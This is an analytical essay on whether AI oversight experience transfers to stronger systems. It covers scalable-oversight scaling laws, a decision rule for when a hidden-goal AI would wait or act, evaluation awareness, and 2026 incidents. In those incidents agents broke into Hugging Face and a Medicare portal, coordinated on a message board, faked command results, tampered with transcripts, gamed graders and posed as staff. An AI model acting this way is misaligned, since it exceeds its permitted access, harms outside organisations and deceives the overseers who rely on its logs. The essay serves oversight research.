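A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, so people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. One of OpenAI's best-known claims shows how that can go wrong. In September 2026 the company published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the Lean code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. The result therefore probably stands, but anyone who thought a computer had checked the paper's argument was mistaken.

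In the other case, the dispute was over what the result meant. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that this part of the mathematics behind particle physics is logically sound. The company presented the result as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. It left the 1,147-page manuscript with a committee of five physicists, who eventually released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, published on a Columbia University mathematics site, objected that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes that form unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory.

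The critic is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity, but the objection rests on a published rule anyone can look up. To make it, the critic had to know the problem well enough to compare what OpenAI had proved with what it had claimed, but did not have to follow 1,147 pages of argument. The committee's assessors seem to have done much the same kind of work. A later post on the same site, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes their review of the Yang–Mills part as mainly a check that the Lean code matched the claims in ordinary language, and calls the assessments of the other parts highly incomplete.

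With a formal proof, people have to understand the claim but no longer have to follow the argument. This helps a lot, because a claim is usually far shorter than its proof, and a person can often understand a question without being able to understand its answer. Understanding the claim still takes an expert, and it could become harder if a system states its results in concepts of its own. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions the manuscripts answered, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, people may less and less often have a question of their own to compare the claims with.

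Few kinds of work have anything like Lean to check results. The software team could state precisely that no customer's payment should go through twice, and could in principle demand a proof that the agent's code meets this condition. But it could not list everything its customers would object to, so no proof could cover it all. Medical advice, company strategy and the choice of research questions are harder still to check, because the outcome may take years to appear and people may then disagree about whether it was good.

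### How oversight success varies with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an attacker tries to defeat a usually weaker guard, and rated each model in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, an attacker 400 points ahead of the guard in a game wins ten times for each loss. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they took from a public ranking based on users' votes. For an attacker 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% in a search for hidden flaws in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates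 allow for a chain of increasingly strong models, each supervising the next, wherever that would help. All the guards were models, and the estimates extend straight lines fitted to the results. In the code games actually played, even the strongest attackers succeeded little more than half the time against the weakest guards. More capable attackers did better there only because their flawed programs worked more often, and those that worked were no harder to detect. The experiments support the view that oversight becomes harder as the gap grows, but how much harder depends heavily on the task. In Mafia, extra ability helped the guards more than the attackers.

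### Where people are still the stronger party

In much of today's oversight, the supervisor is still better at the task than the system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, and it is useful evidence because these agents are among the most capable systems in use. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several levels of difficulty. Even so, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

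An AI classifier judged whether each task behind this figure had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining tasks therefore had clear results and were probably the easiest to check. People may also intervene for reasons that have little to do with a mistake, such as to supply information the agent lacked or to change the request. Despite these limits, the data suggest that many agents still depended on people for direction on long tasks. Such tasks may be closer to the bird example than to the hotel reviews, because the person and the agent each have something to add. Experience from this work can improve how people use these agents now, but it does not show that the same interventions would help an agent that no longer needed them.

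Bodkin and colleagues also point out that the intervention rate doesn't distinguish a researcher who understands the agent's code from one who simply noticed that the result looked wrong and asked for another attempt. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not, work that depended on it would stop until they could. Such an audit could reveal a widening gap in understanding that a log of corrected errors would not show. It would also stop some good work, since a team might be unable to explain a correct result that was beyond it, much as mathematicians could not follow some of OpenAI's manuscripts.

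OpenAI's intervention rate will probably fall as its agents improve, and the company will then face the same problem as the manager who reads the log for system B. The agents may need less correction, or their supervisors may be recognising fewer of the cases that need it. To tell these apart, the company would need evidence other than the interventions, such as faults that appear later or the results of a check that does not depend on the supervisor's ability.

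## What does a clean record show if a system may behave well because it is watched?

A second argument against transfer holds even if supervisors recognise every failure they see. A strategic system could behave well when they are watching and badly when they are not. Its record would then show only how it behaves when watched, so it would be of limited use in deciding whether to end supervision.

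### What 10,000 clean cases establish

Suppose the software team has carefully reviewed 10,000 of its agent's changes and found nothing harmful. If every change had the same probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability of a clean record over *n* changes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 changes, this is below 5% if *p* is higher than about 0.0003. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the agent does harm in at most 3 changes out of 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives approximately this bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

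The agent also works unwatched on 200 high-stakes occasions a year, such as emergency repairs to the payment system at night. If the same limit applies there, the team should expect at most 0.06 harmful acts a year, and the chance of even one is below 6%.

Whether the limit applies to unwatched work depends on why the agent would fail. A careless agent probably forgets unusual cases about as often at night as in the daytime, so its reviewed work is a fair sample. But if an agent chose when to do harm, and would do it on all 200 unwatched occasions and none of the watched ones, its record would be as clean as that of an agent that would never do harm. Another 90,000 clean reviews would lower the limit for watched changes to 3 in 100,000, but the rate of harm on unwatched occasions could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

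The clean record practically rules out a careless agent. Suppose that before the reviews the team thought its agent was 80% likely to be reliable, 15% likely to be careless (harming one change in 1,000) and 5% likely to be waiting for an unwatched moment. A careless agent would have had less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 10,000 reviews without a harmful change. A reliable agent and a waiting agent were equally likely to produce a clean record, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at 80 to 5. The team should now consider the agent 94% likely to be reliable and 6% likely to be waiting. It has good reason to trust the agent more than before, but also to be slightly more suspicious that the agent is behaving strategically.

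A much smaller sample could help if it came from the night repairs. Suppose the team secretly recorded 20 of the year's 200 night repairs, chosen at random. If all 20 were clean, the team could be 95% confident that the agent does harm on no more than about 14% of such nights, or 28 a year. That limit is loose, but 10,000 open reviews could not set any limit on harm at night. The method works only as long as the agent cannot tell when the team is recording.

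### When a system would wait

A system with harmful aims might behave well until a harmful act is likely enough to succeed. Suppose it gains *G* if the act succeeds and loses *C* if people catch it, perhaps because they retrain it or shut it down. Doing nothing brings neither gain nor loss. If the chance of success is *s*, the expected gain from acting is *sG* − (1 − *s*)*C*, which is above zero only when *s* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*).

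| Loss if people catch the system | Chance of success above which it acts |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 90% |
| 99 times the gain | 99% |

If failure would lose a system nine times what success would gain it, systems with a 10%, 50% or 85% chance of success will all refrain from misbehaving and have clean records. If the three are successive versions of one agent, its supervisors will see no change in its behaviour while its chance of success rises from 10% to 85%. They may take the lengthening record as a reason to review less, which raises the chance further.

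Under this rule, deterring the system with a heavier penalty makes it act less often, but also makes its first attempt more likely to succeed. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, the system may act when its chance of success is just over 50%, so people have nearly an even chance of stopping it and learning from the attempt. If the loss is 99 times the gain, they have less than a 1% chance.

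A system that expects better chances later may keep waiting after it passes the threshold, while one that expects developers to replace it has a reason to hurry. If a system would lose 2*G* by doing nothing, the threshold would fall from 90% to 70%. All of this assumes that the system has stable aims, estimates its chances well and compares outcomes by their average value. Future systems may not be like that, and a less calculating one would probably reveal itself sooner.

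### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build much of their case against developing superhuman AI on this problem. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, distinguish two situations. In the first, called Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, called After, it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers need methods that work After, but they can safely test them only Before, because a failed test After might leave nobody to learn from it.

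The supplement gives the example of someone considering making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of their country. As a trial, they make him mock dictator of their town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching, and they could beat him up or refuse him the real job. As dictator of the country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which he could not do in the trial. The trial tested Bob when his chance of getting away with anything was low, so under the decision rule it could not show what he would do if that chance rose above his threshold.

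Yudkowsky and Soares consider some ways around the problem. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it can take over, and train it not to. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could really take over, and being told that it has a weapon is different from having built the weapon and knowing in detail how it works. Developers could instead study the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. Their prediction would depend on a theory of how those states change as an AI becomes superhuman, and they could not have tested that theory on a superhuman AI. The same objection applies to having several superhuman AIs police one another, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

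The supplement compares developers to physicists who know only Newtonian mechanics and accept a bargain with aliens, who will destroy the Earth if the physicists fail to make a delivery to another star. A huge number of confirmed predictions support the physicists' theory, and only a few oddities, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, count against it. The delivery still fails, because Newton's laws are inaccurate at speeds close to that of light.

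This argument shows that Before and After differ, but not that any particular method that works Before will fail After. Newtonian mechanics held in many situations that nobody had tested when Newton published it, and it covers most of what engineers need to send a probe to another planet. Some methods of controlling AI look more fragile than others. A safeguard that works because the system lacks some ability will probably stop working once the system acquires it, whereas training that had really removed a harmful aim might continue to work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they have a strong theory, but they think AI research has no such theory. Without one, developers would struggle to tell which kind of method they had.

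### A long series of Bobs

Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, replies that this picture is too binary. Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, expects AI capabilities to grow continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. He therefore sees no single moment separating Before from After. He also expects people to have better AI for defence and research by the time the more dangerous systems arrive. He notes that the book discusses accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft, but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely.

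In Barak's version there are many Bobs, each more capable than the last. The current ones handle short programming tasks. Later ones will do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, and eventually manage teams of other Bobs. One may become the actual mayor of a town, and a later one may govern a province. The last Bob could take everyone by surprise only if every earlier Bob had concealed its intentions perfectly while still imperfect at everything else. Barak considers this possible but highly unlikely. He expects increasingly large failures along the way, and says that if the story ended badly, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". The incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, at least fit his expectation that failures would come to light before a catastrophe.

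Even small lapses in concealment would soon show. If a system with hidden aims gave itself away on 1% of occasions, 10,000 occasions would produce about 100 visible attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible. To have even a 50% chance of a clean record over 10,000 occasions, it could give itself away no more than about once in 14,000. A widely used model performs far more than 10,000 tasks.

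The 1% is an invented figure, though, and the calculation treats every task as an opportunity to slip. A system that is only waiting may have very little to conceal, because it does its work well, as an honest system would. An imperfect programmer makes mistakes because programming is difficult, but a system can refrain from sabotage just by leaving the code alone. If slips happen mostly when a system tries something in secret, the calculation should count those attempts instead of all tasks, and a patient system could keep their number close to zero.

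Barak doubts that a system would be so patient, since it would have to pursue its own goals covertly, care about nothing except taking over, and identify with future models closely enough to leave the attempt to one of them. The decision rule supports his doubt. Each kind of misconduct has its own gain and loss, so a system with a variety of bad aims would often find small ones worth pursuing right away. A system that would wait years for a chance to seize power might still fake a test result to finish a task, because it would risk little for the small gain. People who discovered the fake result would learn something about the system's honesty, but not necessarily about its larger aims.

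Barak adds that many copies of a model work at the same time, and several companies may release models of similar ability. Even if every copy calculated its chances correctly, people might catch some of the copies that acted. Copies that miscalculated would provide further warnings. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% and the threshold for acting is 90%, but one copy in 1,000 overestimates its chances so badly that it acts. Ten thousand copies would then make about ten attempts, and about five would fail.

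That estimate assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. But they share the same training, so they may all make the same misjudgement or all avoid it. The assumption can therefore make an early warning look more certain than it is, just as it can make the agent look safer than it is in the software team's statistics. Models from different companies would protect better against shared mistakes, unless the companies trained them in much the same way.

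### Sudden changes from gradual progress

Several commenters on Barak's post accept that progress may be gradual but deny that this solves the problem. One writes that, however smooth the transition, people must still carry their methods from a situation where they can learn from failures to one where failure kills them. Another compares AI takeover to a football match and all earlier tests to training for it. Barak answers that there is no single match, because models are already in real-world use and their responsibilities are growing.

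Gradual change in one quantity can produce a sudden change in another. A participant gives the example of repeatedly multiplying a quantity by the same number. The quantity shrinks towards zero if the number is slightly below 1 and grows without limit if it is slightly above 1. Under the decision rule, a system's chance of success may likewise rise by one percentage point at a time, but its behaviour will not change until the chance passes the threshold.

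One commenter describes how a developer might test an AI that behaves well only until it thinks a takeover is likely enough to succeed. Suppose the AI's estimate of its chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act at 23%. A very cautious company might convince one copy that its chance is five points higher than it is. That copy would act on day 18, when its actual chance was 18%, and the company would probably stop it and could then study it. But the company doesn't know the threshold. If the AI acts only at 99%, the same deception would provoke an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The company would also have to measine what the AI believed about its chances, and the commenter thought researchers were about as likely as not to learn how to read an AI's beliefs. Even in the favourable case, the company would run an 18% risk of losing control.

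Some attempts might come early without any trick. A participant who sides with Yudkowsky and Soares grants that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might act anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to arrive later. That would be a valuable warning, but in this participant's view, the situation of an AI with a 95% chance would be just as new.

A commenter whom Barak addresses as Ryan thinks researchers will probably be able to study hidden scheming in advance, but he describes how they could fail. Suppose every AI above a certain level of ability can reliably wait undetected, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only AIs below the lower level, but their methods would have to work on AIs up to the higher one. The AIs that get caught may also differ in important ways from those that don't. Just below the lower level, researchers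 would catch some AIs and miss others, so they couldn't tell whether a new training method had removed an AI's hidden aims or only made it better at hiding them.

Barak agrees that scheming and collusion between AIs are among the hardest things to study. He still expects useful results from current and upcoming models, even if the main result is that the problem gets worse with scale and nobody has a good solution. He claims that people will be able to see things going wrong, which is more modest than claiming that experience will keep us safe. He too believes that current alignment methods will not scale and that researchers need new ones.

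### What remains after the visible failures are fixed

A visible failure helps in the long run only if developers remove its cause, and the usual remedies may remove only the visible misbehavior. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model. Forty have harmful aims, which 30 hide badly and 10 hide well. The developer notices the 30 and retrains them. The training removes the harmful aims from 20 of them, but the other 10 learn to hide theirs well. No version now misbehaves visibly. The number with harmful aims has fallen from 40 to 20, but the number that hide them well has risen from 10 to 20.

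These numbers are invented, and the balance could be much better or worse. The developer would be right to continue if retraining nearly always removed the aim, but if it mostly taught concealment, every repair would make the record cleaner and the danger harder to find. The developer could discard the 30 bad versions, leaving only the ten that hide well. But that would be expensive, and a developer who keeps discarding versions until one passes every test is also selecting for versions that hide well.

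In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring an AI system during training but warn against training it on the monitor's results, since it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The results are more reliable if developers keep them out of training. Developers may still gradually lose this advantage if they change the training whenever the monitor flags something and keep the changes that stop the flags.

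People may also see the failures but not act on them. Barak allows that they could "explain away" a series of growing failures, as shuttle managers did with the eroded seals.

The two sides have also argued about what evidence could bring them closer. Barak complains that people who hold the binary view seem to dismiss any encouraging result because it comes from Before. He asked what findings from current AI would change their expectations. One participant suggested failure rates close to zero on safety tests, with hardly any improper refusals, deleted codebases or lies in the chain of thought. The same participant also suggested a complete human explanation of how GPT-2 Small works, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, but said that neither would probably change their overall view.

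The two requests would provide different kinds of evidence. Failure rates close to zero would show that developers can deal with carelessness and known bad habits, as the software team's 10,000 clean reviews do. But a system that behaves well only while it is watched could also produce those rates. A complete explanation of a model would not depend on how the model behaved while people watched, but it would be of a small, old model. The methods used to produce it would still have to transfer to a superhuman one.

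### Continuity as a planning assumption

DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, also adopts Barak's expectation of gradual progress as a working assumption. They call it approximate continuity, which means roughly that general AI capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. The plan is meant for AI systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to systems more capable than people, but they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

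Shah and colleagues draw two conclusions from this assumption. Developers can test their approach repeatedly and discover flawed assumptions that only appear as capabilities improve. They can also prepare for what might arise over the next several increases in scale, without needing methods that would work on an arbitrarily capable system. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends heavily on the assumption. If AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

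Shah and colleagues' assumption links capabilities to inputs and places no limit on how much can happen in a month. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and start a feedback loop that leaves people very little time to notice problems and react. Ten generations of models would be equally continuous under this assumption whether they took five years or five months. But in five months, people would gain much less experience with each generation, and might still be investigating the failures of one when they started using the next. Shah and colleagues suggest having AI do more of the safety work in that case, which would mean relying on systems with short records.

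A commenter whom Barak calls Daniel raises a similar objection. Like Barak, Daniel expects fairly continuous progress, but thinks it will be too fast for there to be cases in which an AI schemes against its developer, takes over its data centre and is then caught. If such cases occurred repeatedly before an AI could succeed, Daniel would agree that people had several chances to learn to control AIs that powerful. Barak expects slower progress, with many companies frequently releasing models that differ only slightly from the last. Their disagreement about a track record therefore depends partly on how quickly they expect AI to improve.

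Continuous improvement in capabilities also does not reveal every flawed assumption. If an agent slowly gets better at finding passwords, its developers can track the improvement with tests, provided it tries its best. They cannot track a hidden aim this way, because a strategic system behaves as it always has while it is below its threshold. The first conclusion in DeepMind's plan therefore applies best to flaws that change what a system does under observation.

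DeepMind also plans to treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions in case it misbehaves. Developers can test such safeguards by attacking them, as Apollo did with Anthropic's automated check. This provides better evidence about strategic behaviour than any number of clean sessions, because each attack is a real attempt to defeat the safeguard. As with planted errors, though, the test covers only attacks the testers can devise, and a more capable system might devise considerably better ones.

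### When a model recognises a test

The software team's secret recordings depended on the agent not knowing which nights the team had chosen. Tests of AI models have the same requirement, and may not meet it if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. They measured it from the model's chain of thought, so they would have missed any recognition the model did not write down.

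Even at the higher figure, most of a test record could be useful. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests and recognises 20.6% of them as tests. If the other 7,940 are a fair sample of its real work, they put an upper limit of about 4 in 10,000 on its failure rate, compared with 3 in 10,000 if all the tests counted. If it recognises 99%, only 100 useful tests remain. The limit rises to 3%, so there could be six harmful acts on 200 unwatched occasions.

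However, the tests a model fails to recognise may not be a fair sample. A model would probably most easily recognise tests that offer it something dramatic, such as an unguarded password or a way to copy itself to another computer, and those are the tests where testers most need honest results. An average over all tests could therefore look reassuring even if the model recognised nearly every high-stakes test.

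A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside one, just as a pilot who knows he is in a simulator may fly exactly as he would in an aircraft. Testers need to know whether recognition changes what the model does, and Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that it does. Being aware of evaluation made models covertly break rules less often, and being unaware made them do so more often. Training models to stop this behaviour greatly reduced it, but Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

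Both sides can use this result. Barak, one of the researchers, cites it as a case where people observed a tendency to act covertly in current models, long before any of them could take over. The models evidently did not conceal it perfectly. But the same work suggests that a model may behave well in a test partly because it believes it is being tested. Bob's trial as mock dictator was meant to illustrate this possibility. The misconduct was far less serious than an attempt to take over, so neither side can infer from it what a superhuman system would do.

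Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work. They may also benefit when a model mistakes real work for a test, because a model that suspects any task could be a test has a reason to behave well on all of them. This protection lasts only while the model cannot tell which tasks are real. An agent with internet access could check whether a company exists, whether its customers have a history, and whether a payment arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive opportunity to be the hardest for testers to fake, because an AI that had built its own means of escape would know that it worked.

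## Have current systems already acted against their supervisors' limits?

People who doubt that oversight experience transfers often start from the premise that today's AI systems do not work against their supervisors, so the supervisors have had no practice with an opponent. In 2026, agents from several companies entered computer systems without authorisation. Whether these incidents contradict the premise depends on what counts as working against a supervisor.

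### Three grades of adversarial behaviour

The mildest grade is limit-breaking, in which an agent ignores a restriction to finish its task. If the software team forbids its agent to touch the payment database, and the agent edits it anyway to make a test pass, the agent is still trying to do roughly what the team asked. Concealment is more serious because the agent misleads a human or automated monitor about what it is doing, for example by altering its log. The most serious grade is opposition, in which the agent pursues something its overseer does not want and the task does not require, or resists correction so that it can continue.

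An experiment could in principle distinguish an agent that breaks limits to finish its task from one that opposes its overseer. The first should mostly stop breaking limits if the team gives it a task it can finish by permitted means, and it should stop concealing its actions if it loses nothing by being open. An agent that opposes its overseer would carry on in both cases. After a real incident, investigators usually have to infer the agent's aims from its actions and its chain of thought.

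A system that waits for an unwatched moment to break a limit must both oppose its supervisors and hide this from them. When a system breaks limits in plain view, supervisors can at least see the problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It switched off some of its usual safeguards and ran the models as agents in environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

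According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in training needed a missing file on 12 May and left a note asking for it in a shared service meant for installing software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, eventually using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic took the service down on 4 July. Responders then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the service and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July.

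By the following day, agents had internet access again and a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on the company's production machines, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded private code and data.

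Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents in the attack, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, though METR suspects they were killed by an outside process it could not identify. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

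OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, when agents were spreading through OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, by which time the agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken control of a machine that ran the software service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI discovered its part in the earlier attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

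### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the Australian government released in November. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

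Nobody noticed the case at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past runs, and by 12 August it had found the case. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI attributed the month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The harm was small, since the portal held statistics and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

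Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. He also described the break-in as not very sophisticated, so an agent did not need superhuman skill to go unnoticed by a government agency for twelve weeks.

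### Cases from other companies and later months

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), this happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five such cases in the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also reports a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The AISI result is useful because it includes the total number of runs, which company disclosures usually omit. However, the rate comes from cyber tests, so it is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same.

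In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark, found about 40 agents probing its website. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) traces them to an experiment by another research company, Trajectory Labs. The company had asked the agents for official answers to problems that did not exist and had repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Epoch opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff, and in three hours it recorded 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to reach private evaluation logs. Some agents posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one.

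Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After losing the earlier context of its work, an agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them.

Incidents have also occurred in products that people already use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private Signal messages. Meta called such events isolated. The security company NewCore reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open applications on staff accounts. One owner had told their bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every application it had ever been connected to.

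The total number of incidents is unknown. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California sued the company in November. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. No court has ruled on the allegation. OpenAI disputes the allegations as California presents them. It also complains that the suit singles it out for risks the whole industry faces, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026).

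### How long it took people to notice

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used OpenAI's software service as a message board | 12 May | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Gained administrator access to that service | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, 5 July | 9 days (1 day to the first alert) |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 2 days or less |
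| The same attack, recognised as OpenAI's | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Spread through OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 19 July | Same day |
| Entered the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 8 weeks |
| The same entry, as seen by its victim | 18 June | Services Australia, 11 September | 12 weeks |
| Entered three organisations' systems (Anthropic's models) | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Up to 4 months |
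| Probed Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI | Agents still active |

The shortest delays mostly involved agents whose activity was easy to notice. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face at once, and about 40 probed Epoch's site. Responders found the administrator access of 26 June only because the agents had overloaded the service. The single agent in the Medicare portal caused no outage, and OpenAI found it only by searching old records after a much more noticeable incident.

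An early alert also did little good when its recipients misjudged it. On 27 June OpenAI's responders knew within a day that agents were using the software service as a message board, but let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Measuring the delay only up to the first alert can therefore make oversight look much quicker than it was.

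Detection seems to have improved since. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. One quick warning is weak evidence, but we would expect it if people had learned from the earlier cases.

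### What the Hugging Face agents were after

METR had the best evidence on motive. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI's report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the solutions to the evaluation's tasks. METR reached the slightly different conclusion that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI used an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way.

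An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30, but with either motive the agents wanted a passing mark. METR had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

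OpenAI's figures on the tasks come close to the experiment needed to identify limit-breaking. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there, and agents that could finish their tasks mostly did not need the board.

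The agents generally knew they were breaking a limit. In July Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's impression better than Fortune's suggestion. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In one exception, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did so.

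Some agents also concealed what they did, mostly from programs. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked the recorded results of commands. Every example METR found was a small, obvious test, though METR noted that a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is difficult to reconcile with METR's 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded a false result.

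Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but both investigations found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers at OpenAI. The agents were less open with outsiders, and some labelled malicious files sent to Hugging Face as routine diagnostics. People cannot read a thousand transcripts that run to millions of words, so they rely on programs to find out what happened. An agent that deceives those programs may therefore deceive its supervisors too, even if it doesn't intend to.

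Some agents also did things that had little to do with their own task, and this was the closest the incident came to opposition. They ruined their own chances of success in risky experiments so that others could learn from the results, and they wrote of helping "peers" or "the collective". OpenAI had not given them this aim, although it had trained its models to work together in other settings. The group was still trying to pass the evaluation, and METR describes no agent that wanted to harm OpenAI or permanently escape its control. The incident is therefore mainly a case of limit-breaking, with clear concealment from automated checks but no good evidence of opposition.

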